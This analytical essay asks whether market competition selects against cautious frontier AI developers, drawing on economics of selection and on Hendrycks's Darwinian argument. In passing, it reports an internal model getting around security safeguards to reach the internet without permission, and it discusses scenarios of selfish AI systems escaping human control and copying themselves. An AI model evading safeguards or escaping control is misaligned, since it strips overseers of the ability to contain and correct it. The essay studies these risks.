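# Market selection against cautious AI developers

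## Cautious developers, careless developers and the claim about markets

Market selection is the change in an industry's mix of firms that occurs when some kinds of firm grow, survive or raise money more easily than others. Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence fear that it works against caution. They argue that if careful companies grow more slowly, competition will leave careless ones dominating the industry, even when every founder means well. The leaders of the AI company Anthropic are the best-known defenders of the opposite view, that a careful company can attract customers and staff and so push its rivals to become more careful too. They call this a "race to the top".

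Both views are about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as generating text or images. The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and several Chinese companies are some months behind. Precaution means anything a developer does to lower the risk of harm that also uses money or computing power, slows the developer down or reduces its sales. This definition excludes safety measures with none of these effects, because they don't put a developer at a disadvantage.

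### What frontier developers sell, and why they need other people's money

A frontier developer sells the use of its models. Some consumers pay for subscriptions to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Businesses also buy subscriptions, and many pay for an API, which lets their own software send requests to a model and receive answers. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) describes two such customers. The design company Figma used Claude to power a product that turns typed instructions into working apps, and the drug maker Novo Nordisk built a system around Claude to compile its clinical trial reports.

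A developer needs data centres full of specialised chips both to train a model and to answer customers' requests, and it has to reserve that capacity before it knows how much it will sell. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, so it was not short of cash from day to day. But it had also signed seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, and it cannot cancel about 70% of that sum, or some $441 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter sales at $16.8 billion. At that pace, the $441 billion is more than six years of revenue.

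Current sales cannot cover promises of that size, so developers need money from investors. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and another $81 billion in November, when it first sold shares to the public. The November sale was the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A developer that investors disliked would have trouble staying at the frontier, even if its customers liked it.

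Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, US companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come if that purpose "becomes costly" (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

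### What precaution looks like

Developers have several ways of being careful, and each of the main ones has a recent example.

- Testing before release. In 2025 several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues record.
- Delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company had put off pretraining its next model (the first stage of training) until at least January, to improve safety and security. OpenAI had delayed training in September, after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports both cases.
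- Restricted access. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding ways to break into software, in February 2026. Until June it let only a small group of partners in cyber defence use them, according to Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*.
- Refusals. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and some add separate AI models that screen what users ask and what comes back. Amodei says that Anthropic's safeguards on biology are strict enough for biologists to joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this in their sales pitch.
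- Safety research. Anthropic employs researchers who try to work out, from a model's internal workings, why it produces a given output. They could have spent the same hours and computing power on making the product more capable.
- Limits on use. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, recounts.

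Many developers write such measures into a safety framework, a published set of rules on the tests and safeguards they require before they train or release stronger models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of these companies' risk management is still voluntary.

Outsiders often cannot tell how much precaution a developer is taking. StanislavKrym (2026) shared the news of Anthropic's delay on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter wondered whether the company had simply finished pretraining one batch of models and would spend the six weeks refining them, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a sham pause. Neither could check, and a customer or investor who wants to reward caution is in much the same position.

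### The claim, step by step

The argument that markets weed out caution has four steps.

1. Frontier developers differ in how much precaution they take.
2. Precaution costs growth. It uses up money, computing power, time or sales that a less careful rival can turn into a better or earlier product.
3. Developers that grow faster gain a larger share of customers and capital, or other developers copy them.
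4. The average level of precaution in the industry therefore falls, whatever the founders want.

The economist Armen Alchian described the general mechanism in 1950, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks later applied similar reasoning to AI.

Average precaution can fall even if no developer fails or changes its policy. Suppose, hypothetically, that two developers start with equal sales. One spends 10% of its budget on precaution and grows by 80% a year. The other spends 2% and doubles every year. After five years, the careful company is almost nineteen times its original size, but its share of the two companies' combined sales has fallen from 50% to 37%. Average precaution, weighted by sales, has fallen from 6% to about 5%.

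The argument depends mostly on step 2. If a precaution wins more sales than it loses, then by the same arithmetic the careful company gains share. Step 4 is also a weaker claim than it may sound, since the average can fall while a careful company survives or even leads.

For the worst harms, though, developers' average level of caution may be the wrong measure, because a single careless developer could be enough to cause them. The LessWrong essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* makes this point by distinguishing pressure to be safer, which competition can supply, from "making sure nobody acts unsafely", which is much harder.

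Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, puts the pessimistic view bluntly. He says in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that all of the AI labs "succumb to the incentives". He holds the companies responsible for those incentives, arguing that they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law but did not.

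### Selection, adaptation and the race incentive

Tegmark describes companies that give in to competitive pressure. In the invented example, no company gave in, but average precaution still fell. People who argue about AI competition often conflate these two processes with each other and with a motive that can exist without either.

In the example, selection among firms changes the mix because one kind of firm outgrows another. This can happen without anyone lowering a standard or even noticing the change. New entrants also change the mix, and sometimes they raise the average standard. Seven former OpenAI employees, for instance, founded Anthropic in part because they thought OpenAI emphasized commercial products too much and safety too little.

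Adaptation occurs when a firm changes its own conduct under competition, rather than being replaced by another firm. The copying in step 3 is a form of adaptation. Anthropic also adapted in February 2026, when it revised its safety framework. The company had earlier said that it would delay models that might pose unacceptable risks. Under the new version, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, such pauses no longer apply if Anthropic believes it does not lead its competitors. The same firms remained in the market, but Anthropic's rules had changed. Kreps has a similar worry about the future: as Anthropic and OpenAI face more competition from open Chinese models that will probably answer anything, "will they start to rethink some of those guardrails?"

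The race incentive is the gain a firm expects from being ahead of its rivals, which it puts at risk by delaying. In the announcement that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The incentive is stronger if being ahead helps a firm get further ahead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its business plan centers on AI that helps build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

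A race incentive can be strong even when selection is weak. Two developers with so much money that neither could fail might still rush, because each expects to gain a lot by coming first. Selection can also operate without a race, among companies that ignore each other. A race incentive often causes adaptation, but a company may also relax its rules because a customer asked.

These distinctions affect both what counts as evidence and which remedies would work. A shift in market share towards less careful companies would support the claim about selection. A weakened safety framework is evidence of adaptation only if competition caused the change. Founders who control the votes in their company can refuse to adapt, but they cannot stop customers from leaving. An agreement among all developers to slow down would remove much of the race incentive, but a company would still lose sales by refusing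 requests its rivals accept.

### Whose safety?

The word "safety" covers protection for two groups of people. Private safety is protection from failures that hurt the paying customer, such as wrong answers, leaks or unauthorised actions. If a bank's AI assistant reveals confidential documents, the bank suffers, so it has good reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to reveal them.

Public safety is protection from harm to third parties, up to catastrophe. The customer bears little of this harm. If a stranger uses the same model to get instructions for a biological weapon, the bank is in no more danger than anyone else, and it would be in the same danger if it had bought from a different developer. Economists call a harm or benefit to people who are neither buyer nor seller an externality, and factory smoke is the textbook case.

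The developer would not bear most of the harm from a catastrophe either. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. A company can lose no more than it has, and the victims would bear the rest of the loss.

Some safety measures serve both customers and the public. A model that resists manipulation keeps a customer's secrets and is also harder for criminals to misuse, and Amodei told Kahn that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and what businesses want. Other measures protect the public but make the model less useful to customers, such as strict refusals on biology that leave a biologist without help on an ordinary experiment. The pessimists and the people who believe in a race to the top probably disagree most about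 how far private and public safety overlap.

### The race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Dario Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the rival view. It proposes showing by example that responsible practices are possible, then using "market-like forces" to spread them through the industry, rather than hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. Amodei expects other companies to adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them. He also expects good practice to attract talented people, which would push competitors to match it. Finally, he expects published analyses of risk to help the public oversee the industry.

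Recruitment is the channel Amodei describes in most detail. Many candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, and he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, expects customers to favor safer AI. In *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* she compares AI developers to carmakers, who can win buyers by showing that they improved a car after a crash test. She says businesses that build their daily work on a model learn which models make things up less often or produce less harmful content, so the products on sale set "minimum safety standards" for everyone. "Why would you go with a competitor that is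 going to score lower", she asks. Anthropic lists the same idea among its values in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, where it hopes for a world in which developers "must compete" on safety and adds that "the market agrees".

The two siblings disagree with different steps of the four-step claim. Daniela Amodei rejects step 2, at least for the kinds of safety that customers can see, arguing that precaution brings growth. Dario Amodei accepts that precaution can be expensive. In October 2026 he listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially, and he thought that holding back the Mythos-class models had probably used up a good part of a lead of several months. He disagrees with step 3. He says that companies do copy each other, but that they can copy the careful one, and so "we can raise the bar for the entire industry", as Constantin quotes him.

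He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, which he calls "very real", and he presents the race to the top as a powerful way to counteract it. He also acknowledges a difficulty in his own strategy, which is that a careful company does more to raise other companies' standards when it is in the lead, but taking the lead speeds up the whole field.

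## How a market can select against caution without anyone intending it

Dario Amodei's "race to the top" depends on people noticing a good practice and deciding to copy it. Selection among firms can change an industry without any such decision. Economists worked out how around 1950, while arguing about whether real managers maximise profits as textbook firms do.

### Alchian's travellers

Critics of textbook theory had pointed out that managers cannot see the future and rarely do the calculations the theory attributes to them. In his 1950 paper *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian accepted much of this but argued that economists could still predict a good deal. Firms stay in business if they make profits, whether through skill, habit or luck, and disappear if they make losses.

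He asks the reader to imagine thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago, each picking a road at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will soon be, although no traveller knows. The people still driving were only lucky, though onlookers might call them wise. If somebody then moves the petrol to another road, some of the stranded travellers can drive again and the pattern of traffic changes, though nobody has changed course.

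AI developers take different levels of precaution, and they need revenue and investment to keep going. If the money goes to careless developers, they keep going and careful ones stall, even if nobody became careless to get the money. This mechanism has no built-in bias against caution, because careful developers would be the ones to keep going if customers or governments moved the money to them.

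In another of Alchian's examples, wages rise and a researcher asks employers whether they have cut staff in response. All of them truthfully say no. But the firms that already used little labour now have lower costs than the rest and are more likely to survive, so the industry ends up using less labour for each unit of capital. In the same way, every founder of an AI company could truthfully say that competition had never made them cut a precaution, even as the industry became less careful.

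Alchian argues that a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the maximum profit, and that it gets one by doing better than its actual competitors. "As in a race," he writes, the prize goes to the fastest "even if all the competitors loaf". A precaution that every rival also takes therefore puts nobody behind. A developer can also give up some profit for safety and survive, as long as it still makes some, and it can give up more if its rivals waste money in other ways. But competition can only select among strategies that somebody tries, so caution cannot win if nobody founds a careful company, however profitable that company would have been.

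Alchian thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to "venturesome and lucky" people instead of careful ones. Precautions against rare disasters seem a clear example. A developer that skips a test for a rare failure will usually save money without suffering the failure.

Success is also poor evidence of good judgement. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Someone who met only those pairs might think the leading players were skilled at tossing coins. Alchian concludes that a firm's long life proves nothing until we know how many firms started out and what risks they took. Only a handful of frontier developers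 exist, and they have competed for only a few years, so the success of any one of them, including Anthropic, is weak evidence about whether its level of caution, high or low, helped.

### From profit to market share

Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that a firm whose behaviour happens to be consistent with maximising returns will prosper and gain the means to expand, whatever caused the behaviour. A firm that behaves otherwise will tend to lose resources and can survive only if outsiders supply more. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised returns.

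Alchian's view implies that a profitable developer can keep paying for precautions that bring in no sales, while Friedman's implies that competition should gradually eliminate such spending even at a profitable company. Alchian had already warned that an economist who expects firms to converge on the best possible action "may be pushing his luck too far", and later theorists proved that Friedman's conclusion fails under some conditions.

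Even if Friedman's claim is right, firms may spend more than they have to. He discusses American cigarette makers in the Second World War. The government controlled their prices while their costs presumably rose, so simple competitive theory predicted that they would produce less. They produced much more, which Friedman attributes to each company's wish to keep its market share and the value of its brand. An AI developer might pay for safety for the same reason.

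Friedman also thought that asking businesspeople for their reasons was a poor way to test economic theory, about as useful as testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians why they have lived so long. By that standard, Daniela Amodei's confidence that the market will reward safe AI is weak evidence, and so are any founder's good intentions. Sales, growth and what companies do are stronger evidence.

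In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter modeled how profit leads to growth. In their models, firms follow routines, which are settled ways of producing, investing and looking for improvements. Firms with profitable routines invest their earnings in more capacity, so firms using those routines produce a growing share of the industry's output. Suppose two AI developers each own $5 billion of computing capacity. One reinvests $5 billion of profit and doubles its capacity within a year. The other spends $1 billion more on precaution, has $4 billion left to reinvest and grows by 80%.

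This channel is weaker in AI than in an industry that funds its growth from its own earnings. Frontier developers pay for much of their growth with investors' money, the outside supply that Friedman mentioned. Investors can keep funding a careful company through years of lower profit, or stop well before its customers leave.

### The arithmetic of a falling share

Biologists and economists describe this kind of change with the replicator equation:

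ds/dt = s × (g − ḡ)

Here s is the market share of one type of firm, g is that type's growth rate, and ḡ is the industry's average growth rate, weighted by market share. The left-hand side is how fast the share changes. A type gains share when it grows faster than average and loses share when it grows more slowly, even if its own sales are growing quickly.

When growth is measured once a year, a developer's new share is its old share multiplied by (1 + g) and divided by (1 + ḡ). Take again two developers of equal size, one growing by 100% a year and the cautious one by 80%. Their average growth is 90%, so after one year the cautious developer's share is 50% × 1.8 ÷ 1.9, or 47.4%. The average then rises slightly because the faster-growing developer has a larger share of the market, and the next year's shares are calculated from the new average.

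The table continues the example for ten years. As in the earlier version, the cautious company spends 10% of its budget on precaution and the other spends 2%. The last column shows the result if being trusted adds 25 percentage points to the cautious company's annual growth, raising it to 105%.

| Years | Cautious company's share | Average precaution, weighted by sales | Cautious company's share if trust adds 25 points |
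|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 47% | 5.8% | 51% |
| 5 | 37% | 5.0% | 53% |
| 10 | 26% | 4.1% | 56% |

In the first case, the cautious company is about 357 times its original size after ten years, so its founders may never have felt they were losing.

The result depends entirely on the gap in growth. If the cautious company loses c points of growth through precaution and gains b points through the trust it earns, its share falls when c is larger than b and rises when b is larger. In the example c is 20 points, so the company would need 20 points of extra growth from trust to keep its share steady. The equation does not determine b or c. It also assumes that the gap lasts and that neither company changes its policy for ten years, which is hard to believe of AI developers.

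### Hendrycks and Sacks apply the argument to AI

In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for natural selection. Individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the fittest variants spread more successfully. These conditions don't require genes, so Hendrycks thinks natural selection can apply to economies and technologies.

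Hendrycks mainly discusses selection among AI systems, driven by competition between companies. He describes a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails, then gives it control of the inbox and later of bank accounts. Months pass without an error, so the executive checks its work less. The executive also has reason to give it more power because businesses that restrict their AI more tightly are falling behind. In this way, AI systems with fewer constraints spread through the economy. He expects the eventual winners to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at people's expense.

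The story involves at least two kinds of selection. Businesses select among AI systems, and customers select among the businesses that use them. Selection among AI developers is a third kind, and it does not necessarily happen alongside the others. In Hendrycks's example of recommendation algorithms, a social media platform keeps the algorithms that hold users' attention and discontinues the rest, so a single company can select for addictive software even without a rival. He also claims that competitors outcompete any platform that refuses to use addictive methods, but he gives no figures or named cases for this claim about selection among firms.

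Lewontin's conditions are fairly easy to apply to developers. Developers differ in how much precaution they take, and a company's habits this year resemble its habits last year. Whether careful developers also grow more slowly is disputed, but Hendrycks largely assumes it. He writes that there "aren't many market incentives" for research on AI safety, and that a business that breaks the law will most likely outperform its more principled competitors when the crime is lucrative and hard to detect. The second claim is plausible, but it depends on the crime going undetected.

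David Sacks, a technology investor who later became President Trump's AI and crypto czar (Fortune, 2025), made the claim about developers directly. In June 2024, he said on the *All-In* podcast that "the companies that care about safety more than others are going to lose". He called this a "Darwinian effect" in a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, and he thought it might be tragic.

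Sacks predicted which developers would lose, which most statements of the argument don't do, so people can check his prediction. To check it fairly, someone would have to rank developers by how careful they were in 2024, track their sales and model quality, and test whether caution explained the differences. There is no agreed ranking, and Sacks gave no date. Still, Anthropic had the strongest public reputation for caution, and in November 2026 it held the largest initial public offering on record. That counts against the prediction in its simple form, but it doesn't settle the matter, because reputation is an imperfect measure of precaution and Anthropic had loosened its safety framework that February.

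Some people in Sacks's political camp later claimed that one of the four main American AI developers was using talk of AI safety as "a mere commercial tactic". The news site Semafor, which reported the claim in October 2025, called it a convenient line for people in the White House who wanted faster AI development. Semafor's writer thought that Dario Amodei and his colleague Jack Clark were sincere. If the tactic works, a reputation for caution must bring in business, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's prediction. The claim and the prediction can both be true only if developers profit from talking about safety but not from practising it.

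### How Darwinian is competition between developers?

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, replies to a longer academic version of Hendrycks's argument. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but object that these conditions are minimal and that evolution can be more or less Darwinian.

This idea comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations along several scales. At the most Darwinian end, variations are small, individuals inherit their traits from only a few parents, and nobody chooses the result. Technology is far from that end. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, sometimes replace a whole design at once, and borrow from rival companies as well as from their own earlier products.

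Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent people do the selecting. They compare AI development with dog breeding. Breeders have selected many breeds for meekness and obedience, and people often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from reproducing. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions because they vary, inherit their traits and reproduce at different rates, yet the result is close to the opposite of selfishness. But breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for deadliness, so Boudry and Friederich warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they escaped human control, copied themselves and competed for resources.

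Boudry and Friederich object to the prediction that AI systems will be selfish, and their objection is somewhat weaker when applied to careless companies. Customers and investors are the breeders here, and they do choose with foresight, but for their own purposes. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin on this difference between breeding and nature: "Man selects only for his own good". An AI developer's customers therefore select for private safety and have little reason to select for public safety. Every purchase can be deliberate even if nobody chooses the industry's average level of precaution. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge the general problem that market competition can lead to outcomes none of the competitors intended.

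One counterargument is that two industries became safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and a lapse can be ruinous. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the costly legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, measured by expected deaths per unit of energy, including deaths from accidents, although critics had predicted that companies competing to build cheap reactors would let standards slip.

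These cases show that competition does not always erode safety, but they are less useful for predicting what will happen with AI. Airline customers fly in the aircraft, so they have good reason to care whether it crashes. A nuclear accident is a better parallel for public safety, because many of its victims are neighbours who may never have bought power from the plant, but nuclear companies are strictly regulated. Boudry and Friederich themselves add the condition that consumer preferences, regulation, safety standards and liability laws must shape the selection.

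They also list two ways in which AI is harder to regulate than either industry. Engineers understand the specific ways a reactor can fail, such as a loss of coolant, but advanced AI could do harm in many forms that nobody has yet identified. Engineers also know how reactors and aircraft work, whereas the people who build AI systems largely don't understand how those systems work.

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen raised a different complaint about Hendrycks's longer paper in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. Hendrycks put the chance of catastrophe above 80%, and Cowen asked why such a strong claim rested on verbal argument when evolutionary biology and economics both have many formal models.

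Cowen asked for a model that allows for people choosing the AI systems that please them, as they had chosen GPT-4 over GPT-3.5. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, since he doesn't look for ruthlessness in the people he hires. He also wanted the model to include principal-agent contracts, in which one party sets terms that give another reasons to serve its interests, for instance by tying pay to results. If AI systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them.

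Both features fit into the simple model of developers. Customers who like careful products raise b, the growth that comes from trust. Contracts that make suppliers pay for leaks or errors also raise b, because careful suppliers have fewer to pay for. But such contracts normally cover only private safety, and it would take a law or a lawsuit to make suppliers account for the interests of strangers.

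Cowen was right that the verbal argument rests on an unstated assumption. When Hendrycks's argument is applied to developers and written as a model, it holds only if c exceeds b, and he offers examples rather than estimates of the two. The optimists have not measured b either, which also weakens their case. A more elaborate model would not help much until someone measures b.

### What a company passes on

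Unlike an animal's inherited traits, a company's habits can change when the company sees a rival prosper. This is the weakest point in the comparison with natural selection, because selection can build up a trait only if the trait lasts.

Some of a developer's caution lasts. Its staff know how to run certain tests, its engineers expect to wait for the safety team before a release, and its charter and published safety framework stay in force until somebody rewrites them. Nelson and Winter called this sort of thing a routine. Routines probably take longer to build than to remove, since a manager can cancel a test in an afternoon but may need months to assemble a team that can design one.

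Alchian compared imitation in the economy to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. On this view, a practice can outlive the company that invented it, and it can spread without any company failing. Boudry and Friederich similarly observe that technological ideas pass between competitors as well as from one product to the next. They think that natural selection "loses traction" as this sharing increases.

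Deliberate change can reduce precaution much faster than selection does. In the example, ten years of selection reduced average precaution from 6% to 4.1%. The cautious company could have brought the average down to 4% immediately by cutting its own precaution from 10% of its budget to 6%. Frontier developers have already revised their rules within a few years of writing them. If competition makes the industry careless, it will probably do so mainly by making companies change their behaviour for fear of falling behind, well before selection has had time to replace them.

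Companies can also deliberately become more cautious, and Dario Amodei hopes that rivals will do so by imitating Anthropic's practices. Alchian's description of imitation gives this hope some support. He says that firms copy what successful companies have in common because, in an uncertain world, they have few better guides. But they often cannot tell which features caused the success. Rivals may copy Anthropic's safety practices even if it prospers because programmers like its models, but they may also copy the carelessness of a company that prospers because it bought more chips.

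Experience may not correct such mistakes. To learn whether a precaution reduced its sales, a developer would have to compare the same quarter with and without it, but by the time it tries the alternative, the market has changed. Alchian adds that trial and error can fail even in a market that doesn't change. He compares a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of the rock it is on but may never reach the top of the mound, because it would first have to go down. Similarly, a reputation for safety may be more profitable eventually, but a developer would have to accept slower growth until customers trusted it enough to make up the loss. A company that drops every precaution that hurts this quarter's sales would never learn whether such a reputation was worth building.

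## When economic selection fails to remove a firm that forgoes profit

Friedman expected competition to eliminate firms that give up profit. Economists later built mathematical models to check this and found that such a firm sometimes disappears and sometimes outlives its more profitable rivals. None of the models deals with safety, but they still apply to a developer that pays for a precaution that brings in no sales, because that developer is giving up profit.

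### Firms that grow on their own earnings

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) begins with a case favorable to Friedman's argument. Each firm has one owner, and nobody can borrow money or invest in another owner's firm. A firm buys its inputs with money kept from earlier sales and sells the finished goods one period later. The owner then decides how much of the revenue to consume and how much to leave in the business. Firms can follow any rule for choosing what to produce, including a bad one.

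In this economy, a profit maximiser drives out a firm that consistently earns a lower return if the two firms' owners are equally patient. The difference in returns compounds, so the lower-return firm's share of all capital shrinks towards zero.

The condition about patience matters because survival depends on a firm's return multiplied by its owner's discount factor, a number below one that measures how much the owner values consumption next year compared with consumption now. Suppose a careless firm turns each dollar into $1.15 a year and its owner has a discount factor of 0.90. A careful firm turns each dollar into $1.10, but its owner has a discount factor of 0.95. The products are 1.035 and 1.045, so the careful firm wins. Its owner leaves more money in the business, which more than makes up for the lower return. If both owners were equally patient, the careless firm would win.

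Selection can also fail because prices change as firms grow. Blume and Easley simulated an economy in which two inefficient firms expand and contract in a repeating cycle. An entrepreneur then enters with a better technology, one that any efficient economy would use. The entrepreneur loses everything, despite starting with plenty of capital, because the technology isn't profitable enough at the prices the cycle produces.

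### Firms that grow on investors' money

The results change when people can invest in any firm they like. If every investor forecasts correctly, nobody funds an inferior firm, so it never opens and there is nothing for selection to remove. If investors disagree, a firm's survival depends on whether the people who believe in it stay rich.

Blume and Easley give an example with two investors and three technologies. The third technology is inferior because it produces 20% less than the second from the same input. The first investor expects the prices that would hold if everybody were rational. The second always puts 87.5% of their savings into the first technology and the rest into the third. The second investor slowly goes broke only if the first investor starts with more than about 99.94% of the wealth. Otherwise the first technology is short of funds and earns a high return, so the second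 investor's large stake in it more than covers the losses on the third, and the firm using the third technology keeps operating indefinitely.

An investor who forecast correctly no matter how foolishly the others behaved could beat them all. Blume and Easley think it unreasonable to assume that such an investor exists. They conclude that unprofitable firms can survive "through a continual injection of outside funds". Friedman had allowed for outside money as an exception, but he seems to have expected it to run out, and in this model it doesn't have to.

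Someone who made a fortune on chip makers can absorb the losses from misjudging an AI developer for a long time. That person might keep a careful developer going by overrating its profits, or a careless one by underrating its legal risks.

### Why paying out every spare dollar ends in bankruptcy

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) adds luck, which the first model leaves out. Each firm holds a reserve of capital, and its earnings fluctuate randomly around an average. The owner can withdraw money at any time, but the firm goes bankrupt if the reserve reaches zero. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected total of all withdrawals, with later ones discounted.

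An owner who maximises profit in this sense is sure to go bankrupt, and the expected time until bankruptcy is finite. The best policy is to withdraw nothing while the reserve is below a certain limit and to withdraw everything above it. Beyond the limit, another dollar kept in the firm adds less than a dollar of value, so the owner takes it out. The reserve therefore never grows past the limit, where there is always some chance that a run of losses will wipe it out. If the firm returns to the limit often enough, such a run will eventually happen.

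Other policies give the firm a chance of lasting for ever. The simplest is to withdraw a fixed amount each year that is smaller than average earnings. The probability of never going bankrupt is then

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

where m is average yearly earnings, w is the yearly withdrawal, y is the starting reserve and s is the variance of yearly earnings. Take a firm with a reserve of $10 billion that earns $2 billion in an average year, pays out $1 billion and has earnings with a standard deviation of about $3.2 billion, which makes the variance 10. Its chance of surviving for ever is 86%. With a reserve of $20 billion, the chance is 98%.

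Dutta and Radner show that investors will sometimes fund owners who don't maximise profit. Some firms have opportunities to earn more than the market return. Such a firm can offer investors the market return, and its owner can use the surplus to build up reserves. After a long time, almost all the surviving firms are ones that did not maximise profit.

Under the same formula, a precaution improves a firm's chance of survival if it reduces the variance by a larger proportion than it reduces m − w, the yearly surplus. Suppose the firm above spends $200 million a year on a precaution. If the precaution does nothing for the firm's own earnings, its chance of survival falls from 86% to 80%. If the precaution prevents enough costly failures to cut the variance from 10 to 6, the chance rises to 93%. Only the firm's own losses count in this calculation, so it mainly supports precautions that protect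 the firm itself.

Dutta and Radner discuss several limits of their result. A bankrupt firm might raise new money, although they expect its owners to give up eventually if each rescue costs more than the last. An outsider might buy a company that hoards cash and pay the cash out. Their result fails completely if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors then have no reason to accept less than maximum profit. The result has little to do with a young AI developer's present choices, because a company still raising tens of billions of dollars to expand is far from the point where it would rather return money to its owners. But a run of losses is a real danger for a company that has signed hundreds of billions of dollars of contracts it cannot cancel.

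### Giving up profit to hurt a rival

A firm can also survive by making its competitors worse off. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that when firms have market power, meaning each is large enough to affect the others, one that gives up profit may outlast rivals that don't, because it reduces their chances of survival more than its own. Schaffer calls this "spiteful" behaviour.

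Suppose two companies sell the same product and have no production costs. The price in dollars is 120 minus their combined output in millions of units. If each makes 40 million units, the price is $40 and each earns $1.6 billion. Neither can earn more by changing its output alone. If one raises its output to 50 million, the price drops to $30, and that company earns $1.5 billion while its rival earns $1.2 billion. It has given up $100 million to reduce its rival's profit by $400 million. If the company with the lower profit then fails, it will be the profit maximiser.

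Schaffer's mechanism suits a reckless AI developer better than a cautious one. A developer can act spitefully, hurting rivals at its own expense, by selling below cost or releasing a model early to take attention from a competitor's launch. Most precautions do the opposite: when a developer refuses a request, it loses the sale and a rival may gain it. A cautious developer can still use the mechanism in some cases. For example, if it already runs expensive safety tests, a law that requires them of everyone costs its rivals more than it costs the developer.

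### Firms that nobody can replace

Selection works only if a competitor can take the failing firm's place. The economist Stephen Enke, who developed Alchian's argument in 1951, limited his prediction to firms "in active competition with one another" (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). A monopolist can keep making mistakes as long as its customers have no other supplier.

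*Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit* (Leoni, 2008) models a monopolist that must buy inputs in advance and has wrong beliefs about future costs and demand. The worse its beliefs, the lower its long-run profit, but the profit stays above zero unless the beliefs are wildly wrong. Leoni then lets in other firms that differ only in their beliefs. If even one of them predicts accurately and the former monopolist still doesn't, the former monopolist's profit falls to zero in the long run. The monopolist in this model makes errors, whereas a cautious developer may know exactly what its precautions cost. Even so, a lack of competitors protects both firms, and both lose that protection when a rival enters that doesn't forgo the same profit.

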